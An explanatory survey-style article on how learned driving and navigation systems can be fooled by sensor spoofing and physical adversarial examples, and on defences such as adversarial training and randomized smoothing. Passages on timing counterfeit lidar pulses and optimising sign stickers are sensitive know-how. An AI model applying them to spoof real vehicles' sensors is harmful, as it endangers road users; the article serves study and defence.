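# Sensor spoofing and adversarial examples as threats to learned driving and navigation

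## How a learned vehicle turns sensor readings into actions

A self-driving vehicle measures its surroundings with sensors and uses software to decide how to steer, brake and accelerate. Much of that software consists of neural networks, models that are trained on examples instead of being programmed with explicit rules. Drones and delivery robots work the same way. Because the software depends on sensors to detect what is in the street, an attacker can deceive it in two ways. One is sensor spoofing, which means sending a sensor a counterfeit signal, such as laser pulses timed to resemble reflections from a car that is not there. The readings are then false, even if the network interprets them correctly. The other is to place a physical adversarial example in the street, such as a stop sign with stickers in a pattern computed to confuse a network. The camera records the sign accurately, but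 the network misinterprets it.

### From the street to the readings

Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the lane 20 metres ahead of the car. Let w be the state of the world, including the pedestrian, the road, the parked vans, and the car's own position and speed. The sensors, S, turn w into readings x = S(w). A learned function f turns the readings into an action a = f(x), which here should be braking. Combining the two steps gives a = f(S(w)), where the only input to f is x.

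S is itself a chain of stages. Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020) describe the stages of a typical sensor in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a common title in computer security). A transducer turns a physical stimulus such as light or sound into an electrical signal, amplifiers and filters clean up the signal, and a converter turns the result into numbers. Stage i receives a signal sᵢ and some noise nᵢ and outputs sᵢ₊₁ = gᵢ(sᵢ, nᵢ), which enters the next stage. No stage checks where its input came from, which Yan and colleagues call a "chain of blind trust". In their model of an attack, the attacker replaces accidental noise with noise designed to bring the final number to a value the attacker chooses.

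Active sensors emit a signal and measure what comes back. A pulsed lidar fires laser light and times the echo to calculate the distance d = cΔt/2, where c is the speed of light and Δt is the delay. The echo from a pedestrian 20 metres away returns after about 133 nanoseconds, and an echo 10 nanoseconds later would make the pedestrian appear 1.5 metres farther away. Radar uses reflected radio waves, and parking sensors use reflected ultrasound. Passive sensors only receive signals. Cameras take in whatever light arrives, and receivers for satellite navigation systems (GNSS), such as GPS, compute position and time from signals that satellites broadcast. Inertial sensors need no outside signal because they measure the vehicle's own acceleration and rotation.

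| Sensor | What it measures | Awaits an echo? | What it contributes at 20 metres | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour and brightness, as a flat grid of pixels | No | The pedestrian's appearance; distance only by inference | Poor light, bad weather |
| Lidar | Distance to many points | Yes | A cluster of points in the shape of a person | No colour, high cost |
| Radar | Distance and relative speed | Yes | A rough position, vague from side to side | Weak on objects that stand still |
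| Ultrasonic | Distance at close quarters | Yes | Nothing | Range of about 2 metres |
| GNSS | The car's own position, and time | No | Where the car is, nothing about the pedestrian | Tunnels, tall buildings, interference |
| Inertial | The car's own acceleration and rotation | No | How the car is moving | Needs other sensors to correct it |

The limits in the table come from *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Hamon and colleagues, 2021), a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency and Joint Research Centre. Because of these limits, no carmaker would want to rely on one type of sensor. Radar has difficulty detecting a pedestrian who stands still, and a camera has difficulty with one in dark clothes at night. Most vehicles therefore use sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. Dede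 and colleagues point out that this takes some work, because flat images and three-dimensional point clouds are different kinds of data and arrive at different resolutions and rates.

### From the readings to the action

In a modular system, f is a series of programs. A detector draws a box around the pedestrian in the camera image and labels it. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into one person with a position and a speed. Localization estimates the car's position, often against a detailed map. A prediction module estimates where the pedestrian will be in the next few seconds, a planner picks a trajectory that avoids them, and a controller converts the trajectory into steering and braking. Industry mostly used this design when Shen, Wang and colleagues surveyed attacks on the AI in self-driving vehicles (*SoK*, 2022). Companies chose it because engineers can debug the modules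 separately and write safety rules between them.

The modules can absorb an attacker's error or make it worse. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, used 121 papers to trace how errors move from sensor to physical impact. In one case, a lidar attack creates a phantom car. The phantom has to appear very close to cause hard braking directly, and creating one within 5 metres is difficult against modern lidars and robust detectors. But the tracker can follow a phantom at medium range if it moves and persists over many frames. The prediction module then extends the phantom's path into the victim's lane, and the planner brakes for the predicted conflict. The researchers drew graphs of these routes by hand, as expert reconstructions, and checked them against one another. The graphs show which routes are plausible but don't measure how often attacks along them succeed.

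Modularity has drawbacks even without an attacker. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that engineers may tune a detector to a score that has little to do with good driving, and that each hand-over between modules can lose information from the original readings. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) adds that errors in one module carry over to the next.

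The alternative is an end-to-end policy, a learned model that maps sensor readings directly to a trajectory or a control command. The simplest examples map a camera image to a steering angle, as PilotNet did on real roads in 2016. At a crossroads, however, the same image can require different actions depending on where the passenger wants to go. Conditional imitation learning, which *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) cites as a standard case, addresses this by training a network to imitate recorded driving given a high-level command such as "turn left" along with the image and other measurements.

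Later end-to-end systems have more internal structure than the name suggests. UniAD, a 2023 design, has separate parts for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, but its developers organized all of them around the final plan. Guan and colleagues argue that joint training makes a system end-to-end, whether or not it keeps internal structure. The difference from a modular system is therefore partly one of degree, and it matters most for inspection. If the policy outputs a trajectory, a separate program can check it against obstacles and the edge of the road before the car follows it. Raw steering and throttle commands are much harder to check. Failures in a jointly trained network are also harder to diagnose, because they may not trace clearly to one part, and the network may have learned a shortcut, such as relying on the car's own speed and route while making little use of the camera.

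Most of the evidence about attacks concerns modular systems. Of the work that Shen and colleagues collected, mostly from 2017 to 2021, more than 86% targeted perception and no more than 6.2% targeted end-to-end driving. As of 2022, they judged that industry used end-to-end designs only for demonstration. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues excluded learned end-to-end driving from their scope. The "end-to-end" in their full title means that they follow an error through the whole modular pipeline.

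### Single frames and closed loops

Driving is a closed loop, which a test of f on a single stored frame leaves out. At time t the car takes the action aₜ = f(xₜ), the action changes the world to wₜ₊₁, and the next readings are xₜ₊₁ = S(wₜ₊₁). A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour with a camera that takes ten frames a second covers about 1.4 metres between frames. Failing to detect a pedestrian in one frame therefore matters very little, but over twenty consecutive missed frames the car travels about 28 metres, more than the distance it has to stop in.

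An attack that often succeeds on single frames may have no effect on how a vehicle drives. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack on a camera detector alone can succeed in up to 98% of frames and still fail to disturb the tracker that uses its output. They also tested attacks that stop a camera system from recognizing stop signs, in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The results for the detector and for the whole simulated vehicle differed widely and often contradicted each other. Yet only 25.4% of the studies they surveyed had tested a whole system, and for camera object detection, the most popular target, the share was 7.4%. This is partly because a suitable test vehicle cost around $250,000.

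For end-to-end policies, the equivalent of the single-frame test is the open-loop test, in which researchers replay a recorded drive and compare the policy's trajectory with the human driver's. The policy's decisions don't affect what it sees next, so the test cannot show whether it would recover from a mistake. This is a serious gap because small mistakes can compound. As Guan and colleagues describe, a policy that drifts slightly off course encounters views that were rare in its training data, handles them worse, and drifts farther. In real driving, this feedback can turn a modest steering error into a collision, even though it also lets the vehicle recover from one missed frame.

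Closed-loop tests also have problems. They usually take place in simulation, where the rendered images differ from real ones and the algorithms that drive the surrounding traffic can behave unrealistically. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark for end-to-end policies, combines simulation with replay. The policy receives simulated readings that respond to its own actions, while the traffic around it repeats recorded trajectories. Because the recorded drivers do not react, if the policy brakes for a phantom obstacle, the car behind will not slow down, and a tester has to decide whether the resulting crash counts.

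### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Claims about an attack make sense only with a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In driving, the attacker's goal is nearly always to change how the vehicle behaves. An attacker might hide a pedestrian from the car to cause a collision, or make it detect a pedestrian who isn't there so that it stays stuck in the road. Shen and colleagues also found attacks in the literature that aim to make the car break a traffic rule. Theft of location data and attacks that simply stop a component from responding have been studied far less.

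NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes attacks by how much the attacker knows about the learned system. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works, but may still be able to send it inputs and read its outputs, or may build an attack on their own model and hope that it transfers to the target. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Two thirds of the attacks in Shen and colleagues' survey were white-box, though a stranger at the roadside seems unlikely to have full knowledge of a vehicle's system. NIST defends the assumption as a way to test a system against the worst case, and a defence that works against a fully informed attacker should also work against one who knows less.

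These labels can refer to knowledge of either f or S. Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, class the usual GPS attacks as white-box because the attacker must know how the receivers and transmitters work, though such an attacker may know nothing about the vehicle's neural networks. Knowledge of sensors is also often easier to get. Yan and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot tamper with the victim's sensor but can obtain and study a similar one.

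What the attacker can change comes down to three places along the path from w to a.

- **The scene.** The attacker replaces w with an altered world w′, by putting a sticker on a sign or an oddly shaped object on the road. The sensors work as designed and report S(w′). Yan and colleagues give a homely example from outside driving: a hairdryer pointed at a thermometer raises the reading, but the air next to the thermometer really is that hot.
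- **The signal reaching the sensor.** The street stays as it was, and the attacker sends light, radio waves or sound into the sensor so that the readings x′ no longer equal S(w). The attacker needs to reach the sensor with a suitable signal but needs no access to the car's computers. A projector that throws a pattern onto the road changes the scene, while a beam aimed into the camera lens changes the signal. Understanding of these hardware weaknesses was still fragmented when Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, set out to organize it.
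- **The digital data after the sensor.** The sensor measures correctly, and malicious software alters the numbers before f receives them. This takes a foothold inside the vehicle.

In Shen and colleagues' count, 63.0% of attacks worked through the scene, 27.8% through the sensor signal and 11.1% through software, with some using more than one route. Their software category includes attacks that corrupt the training of f, which change the model rather than the readings. Modas and colleagues instead group stickers and counterfeit GPS signals together as "adversarial attacks", and leave tampering with the digital data to ordinary cybersecurity, since anyone who can do it already has complete access to the system. Much of the early research on adversarial examples nevertheless used digital images, where a researcher can change any pixel and measure the size of the change exactly.

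## Adversarial examples and what robust training guarantees

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a learned model make a mistake that a competent observer of the same input would not. In the digital version, the attacker takes an ordinary image x that the network f classifies correctly and adds a change δ, so that f receives x + δ. The change has to be small because a large one could change the correct answer, for example by replacing a stop sign with a tree.

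Researchers write the limit on the change δ as ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. The norm ‖·‖ₚ measures the size of a list of numbers, and ε is the largest size allowed. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which lets the attacker choose between many tiny changes and a few large ones. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes the permitted images as a ball around the original image x. An untargeted attack succeeds if any image in the ball produces a wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs one that produces a particular wrong answer, such as a speed limit sign in place of a stop sign.

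The norm is a rough stand-in for human judgement. Rotating a photograph of a sign by two degrees changes many pixels by large amounts, but people would still recognise the sign. However, using a norm makes robustness measurable. A network's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker can change each image within the limit.

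### How small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation for why changes too small to notice can alter a network's answer. It starts with the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 0.02 and lowers each input that has a negative weight by 0.02. Each change adds 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 to the score, and together they add 2. If scores above zero mean "speed limit" and scores below zero mean "stop", an image that scored −1 now scores +1 and is classified as "speed limit".

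Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. Their typical effect on the score is 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth of the attacker's effect. A classifier can therefore cope with ordinary camera noise and still fail against changes of the same size that all push the score in one direction. In general, the attack moves the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs, so its effect grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

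An attacker can compute a neural network's gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the network's error. Goodfellow and colleagues shifted every pixel by ε in the direction that increased the error. On a network that reads handwritten digits, with ε set to a quarter of the brightness range, this raised the error rate to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. Projected gradient descent (PGD), now a standard test, repeats this with smaller steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the allowed distance of the original.

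Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of their method as evidence that neural networks behave too much like linear classifiers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly. Many networks are made of linear pieces whose boundaries researchers can compute. The paper reports that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. Many small changes to the input can still add up to a large change in a linear classifier's output, but this can't be the full explanation for real networks.

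### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They call any number computed from an image x a feature. For a label y of +1 or −1, a feature φ is useful if the average of y·φ(x) is above zero, so that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker picks the worst δ within the limit for each image. Some features are useful but not robust. For example, a texture too faint for any driver to notice might be slightly more common in photographs of stop signs than of other signs. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that improves accuracy, including this one, which an attacker can reverse with a very small change.

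Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes such as dogs and ships. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network put it in a wrong class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as ships. They trained a fresh network on these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. When they picked the wrong labels at random, the network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. When they gave every class its own fixed wrong label, so that the visible content of each picture consistently pointed to the wrong answer, the network still got 43.7% right. It could only have learned this from the tiny changes, so those changes must have contained patterns that predict the true class in ordinary images.

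The account also explains why attacks transfer. Two networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar fragile features, so a change computed to fool one often fools the other. An attacker without access to a car's network depends on this transfer.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues object that some adversarial examples don't use such features at all. Their paper, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), calls these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one trained network. To find them, they trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether an adversarial image also changed the copies' answers. With a limit of 3/255, about 40% of the successful adversarial images had almost no effect on the copies, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. They then repeated the mislabelling experiment with images designed to fool one network without affecting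 the copies. Accuracy on normal images was 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with fixed ones, no better than guessing.

This narrows the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but doesn't overturn it, and they had allowed for other causes. Bugs seem to matter most when the changes to an image are very small. When larger changes are allowed, an attack mostly uses features that many networks share. The bugs were also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues applied the small random crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training, about 86% of the images built to avoid shared features returned to their correct label, while about 95% of ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's label. That suggests bugs would be of little use on a street, where the view changes constantly, although the experiment used only digital images.

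Other researchers look for the cause inside the network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that the cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts overlap, so changing one disturbs others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that this overlap is enough to make networks vulnerable in artificial settings where they could control it. Gorton and Lewis also note that the field has no consensus on the basic mechanism.

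### From altered pixels to altered objects

With a physical adversarial example, such as the stop sign with stickers, the reading x = S(w) is true and only f is wrong. The attacker has to alter an object in the street and can no longer set individual pixels. A sign fills a few pixels at 50 metres and thousands at 5 metres, its angle changes as the car approaches, and its colours depend on the sun, the printer and the camera. A pattern computed for a single photograph is therefore likely to fail in the next frame. But the change no longer has to be small. A sticker can completely replace the pixels it covers, provided that people take it for graffiti or wear. The attacker is limited by where the pattern can go and what a printer can reproduce, instead of by ε.

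Attackers deal with the changing view by optimising over many views at once. Let T be a random combination of distance, angle and lighting, and y* the wrong answer the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the pattern δ that minimises the average error E_T[J(f(T(w, δ)), y*)], where J measures how far the network's answer is from y*. Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), a well-known attack from 2018, works this way. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its main parts: a mask that keeps the pattern on the sign, a penalty for colours that don't print well, and an average over images taken in different conditions, with rotations and changes of scale.

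Because the attacker optimises an average, the pattern can work very well in some views and badly in others. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that RP2, tested outdoors against the network it was designed for, hid a stop sign in 100% of frames at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% at 5 to 10 metres. This difference matters because a car passes through every distance on its way to the sign.

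### Published sign attacks on commercial cars

For a long time, it was unclear whether such attacks work on cars that people can buy. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Wang and colleagues reviewed six sticker and poster attacks, only two of which had been tried on a commercial vehicle, each on a single car model.

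Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. One could recognize stop signs, two speed limit signs, and one both, which gave five pairs of car and sign. They chose three published attacks that make a sign undetectable, RP2, SIB and FTE. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three. They computed each attack on two publicly available detectors, hoping that it would transfer to the cars. The five pairs, three attacks and two detectors gave 30 combinations. They tested each combination three times at 5 miles an hour, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons.

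The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked all three times in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the car that could read both types of sign. FTE, which had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, failed on all four cars.

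| Attack | Transfer success in its original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars | Success with full knowledge of the detector, averaged over distance | The same, adjusted for sign memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The last column reflects a design that Wang and colleagues discovered. They parked each car in front of a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed that place, whereas ordinary tracking software drops a hidden object within about three seconds.

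If a car remembers the signs it detects, hiding a sign from it becomes harder and faking one becomes easier. Suppose the car has m independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at each with probability f. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time, which has probability fᵐ. To make the car report a sign that isn't there, it has to succeed at least once, which has probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. With f = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding a sign works about 3% of the time and faking one about 97%, so the average success rate per frame isn't enough to tell whether an attack is likely to work.

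The formula treats the chances as independent, and they probably aren't. A pattern that fools the detector at 20 metres is likely to fool it at 19 metres too, so the true success rate for hiding a sign could be higher than the formula gives. Memory alone can't explain the results on the cars either. Every attack on the one car without memory failed, and both successful attacks were on a car that had it. Wang and colleagues call memory a potential major factor, which seems fair, but some of the attacks may have failed to transfer.

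The tests also have limits. The cars moved at 5 miles an hour, which favours the car over the attacker because it has far longer to detect a sign than it would at street speed. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts every car sold by the brands involved, which assumes that one model can represent the rest. The researchers tried only hiding attacks on the cars, although their analysis suggests that memory makes false signs the greater danger.

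### Adversarial training

The most direct way to make a network more robust is to train it on adversarial examples. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce its average error L on the training images. Adversarial training reduces its average error on the worst version of each image:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner part simulates an attack by searching for the most damaging change within the limit. The outer part adjusts the weights so that this change does less harm. The two alternate throughout training, so the attack is updated as the network improves.

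If the inner search in adversarial training always found the worst permitted change, a low final error would mean that no permitted change could greatly increase the network's error on the training images. In practice the search is approximate, usually a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), and a better search might find a more damaging change. Adversarial training therefore offers no formal guarantee, even for permitted changes, only evidence that the network resists the attacks researchers have tried on it.

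In a recent CIFAR-10 experiment by Crawford and colleagues, adversarial training raised a network's robust accuracy against perturbations of 8/255 from 0.7% to 61.6%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 94.1% to 87.8%. The trained network made about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images and still misclassified nearly four in ten attacked images. At 16/255, its robust accuracy was only 14.2%. The researchers trained the network to study the causes of adversarial examples, so its scores illustrate the trade-off rather than the best results in the field. They tested it only with targeted PGD, and a stronger attack could lower its robust accuracy.

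On average, a change of about 3 of the 255 colour steps was enough to disturb the features that copies of the ordinary network share. For the adversarially trained network, it took about 13. Adversarial training made the features sturdier, but a large enough change could still disturb them.

The loss of clean accuracy fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues. If fragile features help a network classify ordinary images, a network that stops using them has less information to work with. But the loss isn't inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a simple problem that has a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier, which ordinary training misses because it doesn't favor that classifier over other accurate ones.

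Chen and colleagues tested adversarial training using recorded drives and OpenPilot, Comma.ai's driver-assistance system, whose network estimates the distance to the car ahead from camera images. The attacks digitally altered the part of the image that showed that car. When the car was within 20 metres, random noise caused an average error of 0.30 metres, while Auto-PGD, a strong version of PGD, caused an average error of 34.45 metres. Retraining the network on a mixture of attacks reduced the Auto-PGD error to 5.84 metres, which is still serious at such a short distance.

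With random noise in the image and the car ahead at 60 to 80 metres, the retrained network placed that car an average of 43 metres too close, whereas the original network had been off by 0.14 metres. An error that large could make a vehicle brake for no reason. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training sacrificed accuracy at long range, but the retrained network's average errors at that range were below 1.5 metres under the other three attacks, so the failure may be specific to noise.

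The choice of training attack also mattered, because training against one attack could make a detector more vulnerable to another. Chen and colleagues retrained a stop sign detector on RP2 examples alone and then tested it with Goodfellow's single-step attack. Its detection score was 40.8%, where 100% is perfect, compared with 72.7% for the undefended detector.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that adversarial training can't. The defender runs a classifier f on many noisy copies of the image, each made by shifting every pixel value by a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the answer f gives most often on these copies. A small deliberate change to the image has little effect on how often f gives each answer, because most of the noisy copies are ones f might have received without the change.

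Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how large a change the vote can withstand. Let pA be the probability that f gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability that it gives the runner-up. The answer of g can't change as long as the ℓ2 size of δ is below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

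The formula comes from bounding how far a change of a given size can shift the vote. A change of size r can lower Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most r/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most the same amount. In the example, a change of 1.16 can move each value by about 2.33, to zero, which leaves the two classes tied at 50%. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the result is tight. For any larger change, some classifier with the same pA and pB would give a different answer, so no larger radius can be certified from those two probabilities alone.

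The guarantee holds against every attack inside the radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Because the defender estimates pA and pB from a sample of noisy copies, there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. It applies to one image at a time and ensures only that g's answer stays the same within the radius, so it can hold even when g confidently misreads a sign. It also covers only changes to a given image, so it doesn't establish that the image accurately shows the street.

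A radius of 1.16 is small for a photograph. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has about 150,000 values. If each value is on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 1.16 spread evenly over them shifts each by less than one of the 255 colour steps. The 8/255 limit that researchers often use with CIFAR-10 would allow a change with an ℓ2 size of about 12 on this image, ten times the radius. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of √3, or about 1.73, which already exceeds the radius, so a sticker that covers hundreds of pixels is much too large for this kind of certificate.

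More noise can extend the radius, but it also makes the image harder to classify, which lowers pA and shrinks the radius. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct answer for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. For the rest, the classifier was wrong or the guarantee didn't reach that far. The method is also slow, because a hundred noisy copies require a hundred runs of the network. In its standard form it certifies only a round ℓ2 ball, although *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on other shapes.

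### Cleaning the image and finding patches

Another approach tries to remove the attack from the image before the network processes it, without changing the network. Chen and colleagues tested several such methods on the same driving software. Median blurring, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, reduced the Auto-PGD error at close range from 34.45 to 25.57 metres. Random resizing and padding reduced it to 5.04 metres, but at 60 to 80 metres it made the network underestimate the distance to the car ahead by about 21 metres, probably because a distant car occupies so few pixels that resizing destroys the detail.

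The most thorough cleaning came from a diffusion model, a generative network that can rebuild a damaged image to resemble a normal photograph. It reduced the close-range error to 4.98 metres and kept errors at longer distances under about 4 metres. But it needed one to two seconds per image, while the simpler methods took about 20 milliseconds. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 14 to 28 metres in one to two seconds, so Chen and colleagues consider the diffusion model's delay unacceptable.

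The stop sign results are harder to interpret. Auto-PGD, the strongest attack in the distance tests, left the undefended detector's score at 95.1%, while random noise reduced it to 70.5%. A strong attack should do at least as well as noise of the same size. Either the noise was much larger or the attack was poorly suited to the detector, and in both cases a high score after cleaning is weak evidence for the defence.

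A more basic problem with all of these tests is that Chen and colleagues describe no adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. They reused prepared sets of attacked images to test the retrained detectors, and they report no attacks recomputed against the cleaning methods. An attacker who knows that the car resizes images at random can optimise over random resizing, just as RP2 optimises over distance and angle. A defence that performs well against old attacks may therefore do much worse once attackers know about it. Smoothing is the exception for changes within its radius, because its guarantee holds however the attacker chose them.

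Patch detection defends against stickers, which change the image by more than the usual norm limits allow. It assumes that the attacker can change pixels by any amount, but only within a compact area. The defence looks for an area with unusual texture or too much influence on the output, for example by covering parts of the image in turn and checking whether the output changes, and removes that area before the main network runs. On a traffic sign, the suspicious area overlaps the sign, so removing it may also remove lettering, while removing too little may leave part of the sticker's pattern in place. Patch detectors also need adaptive tests, because an attacker can optimise a sticker to fool the sign detector and evade the patch detector. A useful test measures how much less effective the sticker is against the sign detector when it must also evade the patch detector.

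## Sensor spoofing and the false scene it reports

Unlike a sticker on a stop sign, sensor spoofing changes the sensor's readings without changing the street. Suppose a car is in a world w where the lane ahead is empty, so a true lidar reading would be S(w). An attacker at the roadside sends counterfeit laser pulses that make the lidar instead report x′, a cluster of points with the size and shape of a car 15 metres ahead. The lidar would have reported the same points in a world w′ where a car really was there, so x′ = S(w′), although the vehicle is in w.

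A network f that outputs "car, 15 metres ahead" for x′ is correct about w′. A person who saw only the points would give the same answer, so x′ isn't an adversarial example.

### Coherent spoofs, incoherent spoofs and jamming

A spoof is coherent if some physically possible scene would have produced the false readings. Formally, the false readings x′ are coherent if S(v) = x′ for at least one world v in the set W of possible worlds, and incoherent otherwise. Real sensors are noisy, so in practice the test is whether some scene would be reasonably likely to produce readings like x′.

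Whether a spoofed input x′ is coherent depends on how many readings it includes. A single lidar frame with a phantom car may match a possible street. But if the phantom is 10 metres farther left in the next frame, a tenth of a second later, a real car would have had to move sideways at 360 kilometres an hour, so the two frames are incoherent together. Similarly, if the camera shows an empty lane in daylight where the lidar reports a car, no single street fits both sensors. To keep a spoof coherent across time and sensors, an attacker has to control much more than one frame.

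Jamming overwhelms or blocks a sensor so that its readings contain little information about any scene. *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 71 papers on attacks against cars, drones and automated guided vehicles, but excluded jamming, partly because it gives the attacker little control over what the vehicle does and partly because it is usually easy to detect. For example, jamming a lidar abruptly changes the density of its points (*Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, 2026). A jammed car may still crash, but its software has a chance to detect the problem and slow down, whereas a coherent spoof gives no such warning.

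### Why a reading carries no proof of origin

The receiver of a digital message can check a signature that the sender computed with a secret key, but an ordinary lidar echo has no signature. The lidar's detector turns light of the right wavelength into an electric current, and the current is the same whether the light came from the lidar's own laser or someone else's. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, point out that cryptography can protect the digital link between a sensor and a computer but cannot authenticate the measurement itself.

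The counterfeit signal doesn't have to be the kind the sensor measures. Sound at the right frequency can make the mechanical parts of a gyroscope or accelerometer resonate, so that the chip reports motion that isn't happening. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) investigated electromagnetic interference as a way to manipulate a lidar's output without a laser. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen call attacks of this type "out-of-band" and treat false lidar echoes separately, because the echoes enter through the channel the sensor normally uses.

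### False echoes and false satellite signals

Light travels about 0.3 metres per nanosecond, so each nanosecond of round-trip delay adds 0.15 metres to the distance that a lidar reports. A wall 40 metres away returns an echo after about 267 nanoseconds. If the lidar accepts a counterfeit pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds earlier, it reports a surface at 25 metres, which is 15 metres too near.

The lidar assigns each point to the direction in which it fired that shot. The attacker therefore controls a false point's direction by choosing which shot to respond to, and its distance by choosing how long to delay the counterfeit pulse. The pulse must be stronger than the true echo, or the lidar will use the echo instead.

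Phantoms close to the victim require the most precise timing. Suppose the attacker is 10 metres away and sends each pulse back as soon as it arrives. The lidar's pulse takes 33 nanoseconds to reach the attacker and the reply takes another 33, so the false point can't appear nearer than 10 metres. To create a point at 5 metres, the attacker's pulse has to reach the lidar 33 nanoseconds after the lidar fires. It therefore has to leave at the moment the lidar fires, so the attacker has to predict the shot. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, call this synchronized spoofing. The attacker observes the lidar's earlier pulses and uses knowledge of its scan pattern to predict when the next ones will come.

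Radar has the same weakness. Radio waves also travel at the speed of light, so an echo that seems to arrive 100 nanoseconds early places an object 15 metres too near. Many car radars measure the delay indirectly, by sweeping the frequency of a continuous signal and comparing the echo with the current transmission, so a false shift in frequency has the same effect as a false delay. Xu and colleagues list published radar attacks that work from more than 5 metres away with equipment costing over $1,000. Attacks on ultrasonic sensors cost less than $100 but work only from less than 5 metres away.

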